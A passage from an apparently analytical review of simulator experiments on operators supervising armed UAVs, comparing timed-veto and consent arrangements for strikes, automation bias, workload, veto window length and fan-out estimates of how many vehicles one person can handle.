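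The miss rate under the veto was therefore 2 in 15, or 13%. Both misses came in the heavy sessions, where the rate was 2 in 9. When operators fired by hand, they destroyed 6 cancelled targets out of a nominal 45, also 13%. The experiment gives no sign that the veto led to more wrongful strikes than firing by hand, but the numbers are far too small to show that the two are equally safe. Even if the 15 cancellations were independent, the 95% confidence interval for the veto's miss rate would run from about 2% to 40%.

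Operators used the exception box for only five of the 13 correct cancellations. In the other eight, they took the target off the UAV's route, which suggests that they were responding to the chat message rather than waiting for a countdown to prompt them. If all eight removals came before the countdown started, operators had seven cancelled targets left to catch with the exception box, and they missed two. The data don't include the timing of the removals, so this is only a guess, but the exception box on its own may have been a much weaker safeguard than the overall miss rate implies.

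### Scores and waiting times

The main measure of performance was a score from 0 to 1,000. Operators earned points for destroying valid targets and photographing the damage, and lost points for wrongful strikes, enemy hits and late returns to base. Scores averaged 734 and ranged from 122 to 1,000. They were significantly lower in the heavy sessions (p = 0.001), but the overall difference between levels of automation fell just short of significance (p = 0.076). In the heavy sessions, veto operators scored significantly higher than active operators but not significantly higher than manual or passive ones, so the results only partly support the claim that the veto produced the best performance.

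A wrongful strike deducted 45 points before scaling, as many as an average valid target was worth. By a rough calculation from the scoring tables, this was about 4% of a perfect score. Five hits from enemy fire, at 10 points each, lowered the score more than one wrongful strike did. Under these rules, a system improves if it destroys two more valid targets but makes one more wrongful strike. Many people would reject that trade, and a harsher penalty could change which level scores best.

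Mitchell and colleagues also measured how long UAVs waited when they needed something from the operator, and divided the waiting into three kinds. Interaction time was the time the operator spent working on the UAV's problem. Queue time was the time a UAV waited while the operator was busy with another one, provided the operator then moved on promptly. The researchers attributed the remaining waiting to a loss of situation awareness, meaning that the operator hadn't realised the UAV needed attention.

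| Kind of waiting | Average per session | Share of waiting, light | Share of waiting, heavy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interaction | 82 s | 32% | 17% |
| Queue | 35 s | 5% | 11% |
| Loss of situation awareness | 264 s | 63% | 72% |

The largest delays thus came from problems that operators had not noticed, and these delays grew with replanning (p = 0.001). A four-minute delay slows the strike when the operator fires by hand, but a 30-second veto window would close long before the delay ended.

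Waiting time due to lost awareness had a correlation of -0.89 with the score, so operators whose UAVs waited longer tended to score lower. But part of this correlation is automatic, because each missed target added 30 seconds to the waiting time and lost the operator the points for destroying it.

Total waiting time was lowest under the veto, but only the difference from the manual level met the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.022). Mitchell and colleagues also describe the differences from the active and passive levels as significant, though their p-values were 0.053 and 0.078. Some reduction was inevitable because software that arms and fires by itself doesn't have to wait for someone to press a button.

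The veto did not clearly free up operators' attention. Mitchell and colleagues estimated spare capacity from how quickly operators answered the commanders' questions in the chat box. Passive and active operators answered faster than manual ones. Veto operators were about as slow as manual ones, even though the software did their arming and firing. The researchers suggest that veto operators needed more mental effort to follow events they weren't controlling. With three people in each group, the veto group may also simply have had slower typists or people who cared less about the questions. Workload ratings on a shortened NASA-TLX did not differ between levels (p = 0.779).

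Operators took an average of 37 seconds to answer a question, longer than the 30-second veto window. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because questions had the lowest priority and some required calculation, whereas cancellations ranked near the top. But it gives an idea of how long a message could wait while an operator managed four UAVs.

### Two ways of coping with overload

In the heavy sessions, some operators could no longer keep up. Mitchell and colleagues observed that some of them gave up on one or more UAVs and concentrated on the rest, which the researchers call cognitive shedding. Others kept trying to manage all four and missed most of their deadlines.

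Cummings and Mitchell illustrate each response with one session. In the first, the operator became confused about how to route one UAV when a new target appeared. He tried several wrong routes, then abandoned that UAV's targets and left it circling for more than seven minutes. He missed three targets but kept two of the other UAVs close to their planned routes. In the second session, the operator left a UAV circling for almost five minutes before realising it had stopped following the plan. While trying to recover, he neglected another UAV and then sent it through a threat area. He missed six targets in all. His performance with the remaining three UAVs improved once he gave up on the first.

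Cummings and Mitchell conclude that operators who temporarily concentrated on fewer UAVs performed better than those who divided their attention among all of them. This seems plausible, but two sessions can't establish it. The operator who coped better may have been more skilled or faced an easier situation when the overload began.

Shedding a UAV also has different consequences when there is a veto. If the operator fires by hand, an abandoned UAV doesn't attack anything, so a few strikes are lost. With a veto, an abandoned UAV that is still on schedule keeps attacking the targets on its route, including any that a commander cancels after the operator has stopped watching. It would then be sensible to send a UAV home before shedding it, but that takes some attention when the operator has least to spare. The published accounts don't report whether any veto operator shed a UAV, so we can't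 tell from the experiment how often this happens.

### The case for automation bias

Veto operators had the highest measured awareness of current events, yet they destroyed more cancelled targets than passive or active operators. Cummings and Mitchell infer from this that veto operators were content to leave arming and firing to the computer and didn't check its actions against the updated orders. In their discussion they write only that this "may be a case of automation bias", but in the abstract and conclusion they write that these operators "exhibited evidence of automation bias".

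The difference in wrongful strikes comes down to one operator. By the reconstruction above, two of the three veto operators hit a cancelled target, compared with one of three at the passive level and one of three at the active level. If the veto made no difference and four of these nine operators were going to make such an error anyway, chance would put at least two of the four in the veto group about 40% of the time. To have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of the 13% error rate, an experiment would need about 140 cancelled targets at each level, or 28 operators instead of three. Cummings and Mitchell warn in the capacity paper that the small number of participants limits how far the results generalise.

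The manual operators' results are a bigger problem for the claim. These operators hit three cancelled targets, the most of any group, even though they had no automated firing to trust. For each wrongful strike, an operator had to arm the weapon and then fire it after the cancellation had arrived. Mitchell and colleagues offer two explanations. Manual operators developed a routine for scanning their displays, and following it may have made their actions automatic. They were also very busy, and there was usually little time between a cancellation and the scheduled strike. Both explanations could also apply to operators with a veto, who will allow a strike if they haven't yet read the cancellation, whether or not they trust the computer.

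The claim about awareness is also doubtful, because the two accounts of the experiment differ on how the researchers measured it. According to the technical report, operators' answers to the chat questions didn't match observers' ratings of their awareness, so the researchers dropped the questions and used the ratings. The journal article gives the same three p-values (0.065, 0.084 and 0.004) but attributes them to the chat questions. *The Impact of Intelligent Aiding for Multiple Unmanned Aerial Vehicle Schedule Management*, by Cummings, Brzezinski and Lee, also describes the measure as observer ratings. Most likely, the journal article misdescribes the measure.

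The rating for understanding current events, on which veto operators did best, combined how often a UAV flew into a threat area and took three or more hits without the operator intervening with how long UAVs waited at targets because the operator had lost track of them. The waiting time measure automatically favours the veto. If an operator overlooks a cancellation under the veto, the UAV fires within seconds and leaves, so it adds little waiting time. If an operator who fires by hand forgets about a UAV, it circles over the target and the rating falls. A high rating under the veto is therefore poor evidence that the operator knew what was happening and trusted the computer anyway.

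Some of the researchers' own observations point away from bias. Mitchell and colleagues noticed that veto operators often removed cancelled targets from the route when the exception box would have been quicker, and took this as a sign that the operators understood the situation and did not trust the automation too much. Yet a few sentences later they attribute the wrongful strikes to complacency. To reconcile the two, they suggest that operators saw replanning as their own job and firing as the computer's. That could be true, and it would be an important finding about timed veto because it would mean that people treat the weapon as somebody else's responsibility. But the explanation rests on only two wrongful strikes and needs to be tested in another experiment.

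MAUVE's records can't show whether operators trusted the software too much or were just busy. The simulator logged mouse clicks, messages and periodic screenshots, which show what the operator did and what was on the screen but not what the operator looked at.

### Why the "active" level was not consent

Cummings and Mitchell compare their results with Ruff's 2002 experiment, in which consent did best. They treat the active level as the closest equivalent to consent and conclude that this form of consent produced the worst performance. The comparison is misleading for strikes because the active level made recommendations only about the schedule. The software never proposed a strike for the operator to approve, and the operator still had to arm and fire every weapon by hand.

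The active level did badly because of how operators used its scheduling advice. When two or more UAVs were going to need attention at once, the display highlighted the conflict and recommended asking headquarters to postpone a target. Headquarters didn't always agree. If $t$ is the number of seconds left before the deadline, the probability of approval was

$$P = 1 - e^{-t/450}.$$

This gives 12% with one minute left, 49% with five minutes and 86% with fifteen. Operators knew that early requests had a better chance, but they didn't know the formula. They waited five seconds for an answer to each request and couldn't make another during that time. In the heavy sessions, active operators made an average of 27 requests, compared with 5 at the manual level.

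Cummings, Brzezinski and Lee give two reasons for this behaviour. Operators had no good rule for when to stop requesting a postponement, so they often kept pursuing one while other UAVs needed their attention. The highlighting also drew their attention to possible conflicts far in the future without showing how a postponement would affect later targets. Solving one conflict sometimes created another, and the operators fell further behind. The researchers later redesigned the display to show the likely effects of a postponement before the operator requested it. These findings have little to do with approving or refusing a strike.

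Later work has nevertheless kept the label. *Automation Architecture for Single Operator, Multiple UAV Command and Control* merges levels 4 and 5 of the Sheridan-Verplank scale into a single category called management by consent. It cites the MAUVE results as evidence that performance under management by consent can fall dramatically when workload rises. The results are useful to designers because they show that a distracting scheduling aid can cause such a fall, but they do not show whether operators approve strikes well.

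Mitchell and colleagues write that they left consent (level 5) out of MAUVE because of its similarity to the veto at level 6. The screens for the two might look almost the same, with a box next to each UAV's schedule and a clock counting down, but if the operator does nothing, the automation acts under veto and not under consent.

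## Experiments that raised workload or shortened the time to decide

A busy operator can let a wrong strike through by never looking at the announcement before the countdown ends, or by looking at it but judging it badly in the few seconds left. In MAUVE, operators made more wrongful strikes when they had more replanning to do, but the simulator's records don't show which of these happened. Other experiments raised the workload or cut the time available while keeping the number of vehicles fixed, and one counted the requests that operators never opened.

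The distinction matters for the choice between consent and exception. As before, let $a$ be the share of announcements that the operator attends to in time, and $e$ the share of wrong proposals that the operator examines but lets through. The miss rate is then $1-a+ae$ under exception and $ae$ under consent. The first row below uses the numbers from the earlier worked example. The other two use invented numbers to show how extra work could raise the miss rate under exception to 55%, either by lowering $a$ or by raising $e$.

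| | Attended to in time | Let through after a look | Miss rate, exception | Miss rate, consent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal load | 80% | 25% | 40% | 20% |
| Operator reaches fewer announcements | 60% | 25% | 55% | 15% |
| Operator judges in a hurry | 80% | 44% | 55% | 35% |

Requiring consent still prevents wrongful strikes if overload mainly keeps operators from getting to strike announcements in time, although more valid strikes are lost. But if overload mainly makes operators judge hastily, wrongful strikes increase under consent as well as under veto.

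### Weapon requests in the ALOA simulator

The most informative experiment is in Lin (2017), *The Impact of Automation and Stress on Human Performance in UAV Operation*, a University of Central Florida dissertation. Its 101 participants (MAUVE had 12) were students with an average age of 19. After about an hour of training, each supervised four UAVs for an hour in ALOA, the Air Force simulator that has a separate level of automation for each task.

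One of the tasks was to authorise weapon releases. The participant saw a deliberately degraded picture of tanks and had to check whether the hostile ones were correctly marked. Hostile and allied tanks differed only slightly, in body width and barrel length. The software recommended "authorize" or "do not authorize" and was right 80% of the time. The participant had 20 seconds to respond. In a second task, the participant had 30 seconds to count the diamonds among 19 to 26 symbols laid over an image, again with a recommendation that was right 80% of the time.

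Lin assigned about half the participants to consent and half to exception for both tasks. The recommendation was sometimes to hold fire, so doing nothing under exception did not always lead to a strike.

Lin varied the workload by changing the number of minor tasks, such as clicking on status lights, answering radio calls and comparing pairs of digits. The dissertation's table lists 102 of these events in the hour for the low-demand groups and 820 for the high-demand groups, or 1.7 and 13.7 a minute. The text gives 6 and 14 a minute, which agrees with the table only for high demand. At the table's rates, four or five minor events would arrive during a 20-second weapon request under high demand, compared with about one for every two requests under low demand. All participants received the same number of weapon requests. Lin told them that these requests took priority over the minor tasks,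 so an operator who followed the instructions would have dropped the minor tasks first.

Many participants left requests unopened. Lin counted these requests and calls this neglect. The dissertation gives overall averages and the figure for weapon requests under high demand. The other three figures in the table can be calculated from these if the groups were the same size.

| Requests never opened, per participant | Low demand | High demand |
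|---|---|---|
| Weapon release (20 seconds) | 5.8 | 12.0 |
| Image analysis (30 seconds) | 2.0 | 4.8 |

High demand roughly doubled the number of weapon requests that participants never looked at. It also raised workload on the NASA-TLX from 46.2 to 57.1 and lowered average accuracy on the two tasks from 80.9% to 77.1%. The session gives little information about fatigue. Wohleber, Matthews and colleagues (2019) studied fatigue in a separate simulation, reported in *Vigilance and Automation Dependence in Operation of Multiple Unmanned Aerial Systems (UAS)*.

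Averaged over the two tasks, participants also left more requests unopened under exception (7.1) than under consent (5.1). The difference is only just significant (p is about 0.04), but it bears on the worked example's assumption that people attend to the same share of announcements under both arrangements. If the operator in that example missed 20% of announcements under consent and proportionally more (28%) under exception, wrongful strikes per 100 announcements would rise from 4 to 4.6. This is a fairly small change, and most of the difference between consent and exception would still come from what the software does with unanswered requests.

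### Which errors overload added

Participants averaged 75.7% accuracy on the weapon task. A participant who did nothing under exception would have scored 80%, because the software would have acted on its own recommendations. The comparison is somewhat unfair to participants, since their average includes results under consent, where Lin scored every unanswered request as an error. Still, participants do not seem to have added much to the software's accuracy on this task.

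Accuracy on its own doesn't show how many of the software's mistakes they caught, but Lin also reports reliance, the share of requests on which participants followed the recommendation. This was 72.9% for the weapon task. There were only two options, so anyone who rejected a wrong recommendation automatically chose the right one. Out of 100 requests, 80 of them with correct advice, let $x$ be the number of wrong recommendations that stood and $y$ the number of correct ones that participants did not follow. Then

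$$\text{accuracy} = 100 - x - y, \qquad \text{reliance} = 80 - y + x.$$

Solving these gives $x = 8.6$ and $y = 15.7$. Participants left about 43% of the software's mistakes uncorrected and did not follow about 20% of its correct recommendations. Unanswered requests under consent make both figures slightly too high. Some of the mistakes were recommendations to hold fire on a valid target, so the 43% isn't a rate of wrongful strikes. The figure does suggest that people often fail to correct a machine when the evidence is hard to read, even if they open most of the requests.

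The same equations show which errors became more common under high demand. Reliance in the weapon task fell from 75.4% to 70.5%. Lin reports that accuracy fell by an average of 3.8 points across both tasks, and the fall seems to have been somewhat larger in the weapon task. If that fall was between 4 and 6 points, $x$ changed by about half a point at most, while $y$ rose by 4 to 5 points. So nearly all of the additional errors were correct recommendations that participants overrode or didn't answer, and there is no sign that they approved more bad advice.

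In *Overload and automation-dependence in a multi-UAS simulation* (2020), apparently an analysis of the same 101 students, Lin, Matthews and colleagues found that busy participants tended to depend less on fairly reliable software. The tendency was especially evident in highly conscientious participants, who seemed to take charge personally when demand was high. The researchers had predicted that busy people would depend more on the software to save effort.

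That may be right, but the scoring could produce much of the same pattern. Under consent, an unanswered request counts towards the total but not as agreement, so reliance falls when people leave more requests unanswered, even if their opinion of the software hasn't changed. Lin's formulas for exception have no category for unanswered requests, so these must have either counted as agreement or been left out of the total. If participants followed the advice on 80% of the requests they answered at both levels of demand, an increase of 12 to 16 percentage points in unanswered requests would account for the entire drop in reliance. The six additional weapon requests that participants never opened would produce that increase if there were roughly 40 to 50 weapon requests in the hour.

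The scoring also affects the comparison between consent and exception. Reliance was significantly higher under exception (75.6%) than under consent (72.8%), but unanswered requests lower the figure only under consent. Lin found that people with more video-game expertise tended to be more accurate on the weapon task, rely on the software more and neglect fewer requests. All three would follow if experienced players answered more requests. The finding about conscientiousness is harder to explain this way, unless conscientious people left more weapon requests unanswered when they were busy. The count of unopened requests is the most trustworthy result of the experiment because it doesn't depend on this scoring.

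### Help that switches on under overload

Some researchers have tried adaptive automation, which is meant to give operators more help only when they need it. The software takes over more or less of the work during a mission, depending on events, the operator's performance or physiological signs of strain.

Russell's 2005 dissertation at the Air Force Institute of Technology, *Operator State Estimation for Adaptive Aiding in Uninhabited Combat Air Vehicles*, used a simulated bombing task to test aiding triggered by the operator's physiological state. Operators directed armed UAVs against enemy air defences, picked out targets in radar images and dealt with vehicle faults. A neural network used brain activity and other physiological signals to estimate whether the operator was overloaded, and the system provided help when the estimate indicated overload.

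With this help, operators missed 67% fewer weapon releases. Operators who got help at random times did no better than those who got none, so the benefit depended on the timing of the help, not just the amount. Glenn Wilson, who sponsored the work, published a paper on adaptive aid with Russell in 2007.

A missed weapon release is a strike that was not carried out, so the 67% is not evidence that the help also prevented wrongful strikes. Overload is also difficult to detect. Russell built several physiological gauges of mental load from experiments with six operators, and they classified the operator's state correctly 59 to 91% of the time. Even the most accurate gauge would sometimes trigger help unnecessarily or miss an overload.

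An operator's performance can also trigger automation. *Adaptive Automation for Human Supervision of Multiple Uninhabited Vehicles* (Parasuraman, Cosenzo and De Visser, 2009) describes an experiment in which participants supervised a UAV and a ground vehicle in short reconnaissance missions. When the UAV found a possible target, participants had six seconds to zoom in and identify it before it disappeared. They also had to answer radio calls within five seconds and notice when an icon moved on the map. The study compared no automation, an automatic target recogniser that was always on, and a recogniser that came on only if the participant noticed too few of the icon movements.

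Participants noticed more changes, had better situation awareness and reported lower workload with either form of the recogniser than without it. The adaptive version improved change detection and reduced workload more than the permanent one did. Nobody fired a weapon, but an operator also has to notice a strike announcement on a crowded screen before answering it. Parasuraman and colleagues cite an experiment by Durlach (2004) in which people normally detected 79% of icon movements on a command map, but only 37% when a window closed at the same moment. Operators might also miss an announcement that appears while something else on the screen is changing, however long the countdown is.

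Performance triggers also have weaknesses. Miller's master's thesis at the Air Force Institute of Technology, *Evaluation of an Adaptive Automation Trigger Based on Task Performance* (2013), compared two of them in the ALOA simulator with 32 volunteers, mostly military employees. Each time a participant completed a task, the software compared the time taken with an expected range, which was 10 to 13 seconds for an image. A response slower than the range added a point to a running total, and a faster one subtracted a point. The image task became more automated when the total reached its upper limit and less automated when it reached its lower limit.

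Miller counted every task equally for one group and, for the other, multiplied the points by a weight based on the task's priority and rarity. Spotting an unknown aircraft counted five times as much as checking an image or fixing a status fault, and planning a mission counted six times as much. The two groups performed about equally well overall, but the automation's changes surprised the group with weighted tasks significantly less, which should also reduce mode errors.

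Both triggers measured speed, so if an operator approved images quickly without really looking at them, the software would treat the operator as coping well. Only completed tasks affected the total, so an operator could ignore a task without the trigger registering it. Miller reports that in the earlier ALOA studies, many participants admitted ignoring the image task, which had top priority, because it took a lot of thought, and working instead on simple tasks that often needed just one click. Lin's participants seem to have made a similar choice with weapon requests.

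The software's response to detected overload also matters. A recogniser that labels targets gives the operator more information without changing the operator's role in the decision. Moving an overloaded operator from consent to exception would be much riskier, because weapons would start firing by default when the operator was reading the fewest announcements. Where the mission allows it, slowing the rate of announcements or giving the operator more time would avoid this risk.

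### How often the software asks

Sometimes the software itself creates the workload. In *The Role of Human-Automation Consensus in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Scheduling*, Cummings, Clare and Hart (2010) had operators supervise a network of unmanned vehicles that could plan their own work. The researchers compared three rates at which the software prompted the operator to consider a new plan. Rapid replanning led to high workload and ultimately to poorer overall system performance.

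Some operators also added to their own workload by ignoring the prompts and imposing rapid changes of plan, which kept the vehicles from working at full capacity. Operators with video-game experience tended to cooperate more with the software and did better. In a follow-up experiment (*Assessing Operator Strategies for Adjusting Replan Alerts in Controlling Multiple Unmanned Vehicles*), operators could adjust the rate of prompting. Most did, and they favoured particular intervals regardless of the interval they started with.

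Software can produce proposals faster than a person can evaluate them. *The Impact of Human–Automation Collaboration in Decentralized Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Control*, by Cummings, How and colleagues, describes an MIT simulator whose planner could plan ten tasks for four vehicles in less than a second. A person would need minutes or hours for comparable problems. Weapon release in the simulator required the operator's consent, so the operator had to confirm that a target was hostile and then approve the strike.

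The replanning results are hard to apply to timed veto. If the operator ignores a prompt to replan, the vehicles can usually continue with the old plan, but if the operator ignores a strike announcement under timed veto, the weapon fires. Operators also can't choose their own interval when several targets have fixed strike times. The experiments support limiting how many proposals the software makes, since each additional one leaves the operator less time for the others.

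### The length of the window itself

No experiment with simulated armed UAVs seems to have varied only the length of the veto window, though this is probably the measurement that a designer of a timed veto would most want. Participants neglected more requests in Lin's 20-second weapon task than in Lin's 30-second task. But the weapon task used blurred pictures of nearly identical tanks, while the other involved counting shapes, so participants may have avoided the weapon requests because they were harder.

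The closest experiment involving weapons was about planning. In *Effects of Time Pressure on the Use of an Automated Decision Support* (Boussemart, Donmez and colleagues, 2009), participants matched missiles to missions, either by hand or by calling up a computer-generated solution. They had five minutes in the relaxed condition. They also started with five minutes in the pressured condition, but after three and a half minutes headquarters reversed the order of priorities, leaving them 90 seconds to redo the plan.

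Time pressure doubled the odds of greater use of the automation among the 16 participants analysed (95% confidence interval 1.16 to 3.42), but performance did not change significantly. The best plan under pressure came from a participant who trusted the software, accepted its solution and then swapped a single pair of missiles. Other participants said afterwards that they should have called up the software but had been under too much pressure to think of it.

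This result differs from Lin's, but the decisions also differed. The missile software's plans always met the basic technical requirements, even if they weren't the best, so accepting them was a reasonable shortcut. In Lin's experiment, a fifth of the weapon recommendations were wrong. Boussemart and colleagues also changed the participants' orders when they cut the time available, so they can't attribute the effect to the deadline alone.

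Experiments on searching images for targets isolate time pressure better. *Human-Automation Performance Under Time Pressure Has Limited Benefits* describes an earlier experiment by Rice and Keller (2009), in which people with plenty of time often overruled a highly reliable aid and did worse than the aid would have alone. Under time pressure, they followed the aid more and did as well as it or better. In the paper's own experiment, time pressure helped in this way only when the target was hard to find.

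Operators under time pressure can be more accurate overall while stopping fewer wrong strikes, so better accuracy does not mean that a short veto window is safe. Suppose the software proposes 100 strikes and 95 are right. An operator with enough time stops 3 of the 5 wrong strikes but also 10 of the right ones, for an accuracy of 88% and a miss rate of 40%. An operator in a hurry lets everything through, for an accuracy of 95% and a miss rate of 100%.

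People may also keep following the aid after time pressure eases. In *Retention of a time pressure heuristic in a target identification task* (2010), participants who had worked under time pressure in a first session kept following the aid in a second, even when they had more time to overrule it. Following it was a good strategy in that task. If the same happened with strike announcements, operators who trained with short countdowns might keep letting proposals through when the countdowns were longer.

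Reynolds's participants almost never ran out of time with a 15-second window, while Lin's often failed to open a weapon request within 20 seconds. The shorter window caused less trouble because the task was easier and the operators had less to do. An adequate window therefore depends on the task and workload, and comparing windows across experiments can't establish one length that works in general.

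A simple model shows why the missing measurement could matter a lot. Suppose the delay before an operator gets to an announcement varies randomly with an average of $\tau$ seconds, and follows an exponential distribution. With a window of $T$ seconds, the share of announcements that the operator never reaches is

$$1-a = e^{-T/\tau},$$

where $e$ is now the base of natural logarithms. If the average delay is 20 seconds, the operator never reaches 61% of announcements with a 10-second window, 37% with a 20-second window and 14% with a 40-second window. Doubling the workload could have about the same effect as halving the window, if it doubled the average delay. The numbers are invented, and real delays may well follow a different curve.

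The model covers only announcements that the operator never sees. How hurried a judgement is depends on the time left when the operator opens the announcement, which can be much shorter than the full window. An operator who opens a 20-second announcement after 15 seconds has the same 5 seconds to decide as one who opens a 5-second announcement immediately. To separate neglect from hurried judgement, an experimenter would have to vary the window and record when the operator opened each announcement.

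## How results change as the number of vehicles grows

Each added vehicle brings more strike announcements and makes it more likely that one arrives while the operator is busy with another vehicle. Only a few experiments have varied the number of UAVs, and they mostly measured how late operators were. Operators were clearly slower with five UAVs than with three. There is much less evidence on whether their judgment of targets also gets worse with more vehicles. The largest numbers in the literature, such as 12 missiles or 100 drones per person, come from tasks in which each vehicle needed little from the operator.

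### Three UAVs and five

In *Managing Multiple Uninhabited Aerial Vehicles*, Nelson, Lefebvre and Andre (2004) had 24 US Air Force Academy cadets supervise three UAVs in one eight-minute run and five in another. They used MIIIRO, the simulator in which Reynolds later compared management by consent with management by exception. In an earlier MIIIRO experiment with two and four UAVs, the number of UAVs made no significant difference except in combination with other variables.

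The cadets had five tasks, in order of priority: identifying unknown aircraft, checking new routes proposed by the software, picking out enemy tanks in images, restoring a status light and counting symbols on the map. Before the runs began, they had to practise until they performed every task perfectly.

| Average | 3 UAVs | 5 UAVs |
|---|---|---|
| Enemy tanks correctly targeted | 92% | 92% |
| Status-light tasks completed correctly | 91% | 71% |
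| Time to accept or reject a new route | 6.1 s | 7.7 s |
| Time to identify an unknown aircraft | 8.5 s | 11.9 s |
| Workload (Modified Cooper-Harper scale) | 4.2 | 7.0 |

Every difference in the table was significant except the one for tanks. The share of failures on the status light task, which had a 10-second deadline, rose from 9% to 29%. This was one of the lowest-priority tasks, so the cadets may have neglected it to keep up with the others. A real operator would presumably rank a strike announcement much higher. But the cadets also took 40% longer to deal with unknown aircraft, their top priority.

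Because of that slowdown, a short veto window that works for three UAVs may be too short for five. Suppose operators took as long over strike announcements as the cadets took over unknown aircraft, and the delays followed the exponential curve used earlier for announcements that operators never reach. With a 15-second window, operators would fail to answer 17% of announcements in time with three UAVs and 28% with five. With a 30-second window, they would miss 3% and 8%. These figures are probably too high, because real response times usually cluster more closely around their average.

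The unchanged 92% for tanks is the share of enemy tanks that the cadets targeted, so the other 8% correspond to lost strikes. The figure leaves out any friendly tanks they targeted by mistake, which would correspond to wrongful strikes. The cadets also picked out the tanks themselves, so the figure doesn't measure how well they would have caught a machine's mistakes.

The route proposals were closer to a consent task. The cadets were supposed to accept each new route unless it passed through a threat area or crossed another UAV's route. Going from three UAVs to five doubled the number of other routes they had to compare with each proposal, from two to four, but the time per decision rose by only 26%. The cadets may have been able to spot a crossing at a glance, or they may have checked less carefully. The share of bad routes they accepted would help show which, but Nelson and colleagues report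 only the times.

The researchers also don't state whether the number of images and route proposals rose with the number of UAVs. If it did, the extra events caused part of the decline, and that part would also have occurred with three busier UAVs. No UAV caught fire or was hit during the runs. The researchers suspected that such emergencies might justify giving each supervisor only two or three UAVs.

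### More vehicles under consent and under exception

Wasson varied the number of vehicles per operator and compared management by consent with management by exception, as did Liu, Wasson and Vincenzi (2009) in *Effects of System Automation Management Strategies and Multi-mission Operator-to-vehicle Ratio*. They expected the best number of vehicles to depend on the level of automation. If it does, a system might need to change its level of automation whenever an operator gains or loses a vehicle. The results that Reynolds quotes from Wasson compare the two strategies on one pair of missions, so they can't show at what number of vehicles performance fell, or whether missed deadlines or wrong decisions caused the fall.

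Extending the earlier example shows why the number of vehicles might affect timed veto and consent differently. Suppose each UAV announces 10 strikes an hour, one of them wrong, and the operator can check 40 announcements an hour. As before, the operator stops 75% of the wrong strikes they check and mistakenly stops 5% of the right ones.

| Per hour | 4 UAVs | 8 UAVs | 12 UAVs |
|---|---|---|---|
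| Announcements that nobody checks | 0 | 40 | 80 |
| Wrongful strikes, exception | 1 | 5 | 9 |
| Wrongful strikes, consent | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Valid targets struck, exception | 34.2 | 70.2 | 106.2 |
| Valid targets struck, consent | 34.2 | 34.2 | 34.2 |

With up to four UAVs, the arrangements give the same results. Beyond four, extra UAVs add no strikes under consent, because the operator can't approve any more. Under exception, each extra UAV adds nine valid strikes and one wrongful strike an hour. In this example, exception lets one person run more vehicles only because the additional strikes go ahead without review. A study that measures performance by targets destroyed would show a large advantage for exception, even though the operator reviews no more strikes than with four UAVs.

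The numbers are invented. Real operators might hurry their checks as the queue grew, or give up on some vehicles, as some MAUVE operators did.

### Twelve missiles and other maximums

Cummings and Guerlain (2007) had operators redirect Tactical Tomahawk cruise missiles in flight. Operators could control up to 12 missiles, according to *Automation Architecture for Single Operator, Multiple UAV Command and Control*, a review of multi-vehicle experiments by Cummings, Bruni and colleagues. The missiles flew and navigated entirely by themselves, and operators intervened only in the mission. Missiles fly fast and don't return, which leaves little time or fuel for detailed instructions.

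To compare this result with those of other studies, the review lists the largest number of vehicles that operators controlled effectively in each study and the approximate level of automation. The table leaves out three set-ups with small UAVs, in which the maximum was one or two. "Consent" here is the review's merged category, which also includes software that only makes a suggestion.

| Vehicles | Automation of navigation | Automation of mission decisions | Maximum |
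|---|---|---|---|
| UAVs in Ruff's experiments | Consent to exception | Consent | 4 |
| Dunlap's combat UAVs | Consent | Consent | 4 |
| Combat UAVs attacking air defences | Consent | Several options to consent | 5 |
| Wide-area search munitions | Full | Consent to exception | 8 |
| Aircraft under air traffic control | Exception | Not applicable | 11 |
| Tomahawk missiles | Full | Consent | 12 |

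Cummings, Bruni and colleagues observe that the maximum number of vehicles per operator stays at four or five with consent and some help with navigation, and reaches 8 to 12 only when the automation can act unless vetoed, in either navigation or mission decisions. Automated navigation distinguishes the three highest results more clearly than a veto over mission decisions does. It frees the operator from steering and has no direct connection with who authorises a strike. The study with the most vehicles in their table used consent for mission decisions, so the pattern is not evidence that a veto over strikes lets one person supervise more weapons.

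The maximums were also obtained in different ways. The figure of five for combat UAVs is a prediction from a model that minimised the cost of a mission, and one of the two papers cited for it used MAUVE, in which operators always had four. In the model, performance became significantly worse beyond about five UAVs, and the best number was between two and four. The review lists operating costs such as fuel, missed targets and delays, but no cost for striking a wrong target. Including one could change the best number.

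In most of the other studies, the maximum depended on an expert observer's judgment that operators were performing acceptably. Cummings, Bruni and colleagues call the lack of measurable performance standards a common limitation of these studies. They also assigned the levels of automation after the fact, to experiments that other researchers had designed for different purposes. The table can support a rough trend, but it can't show that a thirteenth missile would have caused failures, or whether operators would have given orders late or given the wrong ones.

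Dunlap's work, in which operators fell into habitual consent, is more directly about strikes. He tested four, six and eight armed UAVs in increasingly complex environments, and his final design gave the operator only four. The review relates the wrongful strikes only to the level of automation. Separate figures for four, six and eight UAVs would have been the most relevant data available on whether such strikes rise with the number of vehicles.

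### Fan-out, a formula for operator capacity

Researchers have also tried to calculate how many vehicles one person can handle. The usual starting point is fan-out, a measure that came from work on ground robots. *Neglect time* is how long a vehicle can operate unattended before its performance drops below an acceptable level. *Interaction time* is how long the operator then needs to bring it back to that level. With $NT$ for neglect time and $IT$ for interaction time, fan-out is

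$$FO = \frac{NT + IT}{IT} = \frac{NT}{IT} + 1.$$

Suppose a UAV can run for 150 seconds unattended and then needs 30 seconds of the operator's time. While it runs, the operator can spend 30 seconds on each of five other UAVs and return to the first just as it needs attention again. The fan-out is therefore $150/30 + 1 = 6$.

This perfect schedule leaves the operator no slack, because each UAV takes 30 of every 180 seconds and there are six of them. Cummings and Mitchell cite several studies, including the one on Tomahawk missiles, in which performance fell significantly once operators were busy more than 70% of the time. In the example, four UAVs would keep the operator busy 67% of the time and five would take 83%, so by that standard the practical limit is four.

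The formula also assumes that no UAV ever has to wait. Cummings and Mitchell therefore add up two of the kinds of waiting they measured in MAUVE. If $WTQ$ is a wait in the operator's queue and $WTSA$ a wait caused by lost situation awareness, then

$$WT = \sum_{i=1}^{X} WTQ_i + \sum_{j=1}^{Y} WTSA_j,$$

where $X$ is the number of queues that form and $Y$ the number of periods in which lost awareness causes a wait. They add this total to the interaction time:

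$$FO = \frac{NT}{IT + WT} + 1.$$

If each UAV in the example waits 30 seconds before the operator attends to it, the fan-out falls from 6 to $150/(30+30) + 1 = 3.5$, so the operator can supervise at most three UAVs instead of six.

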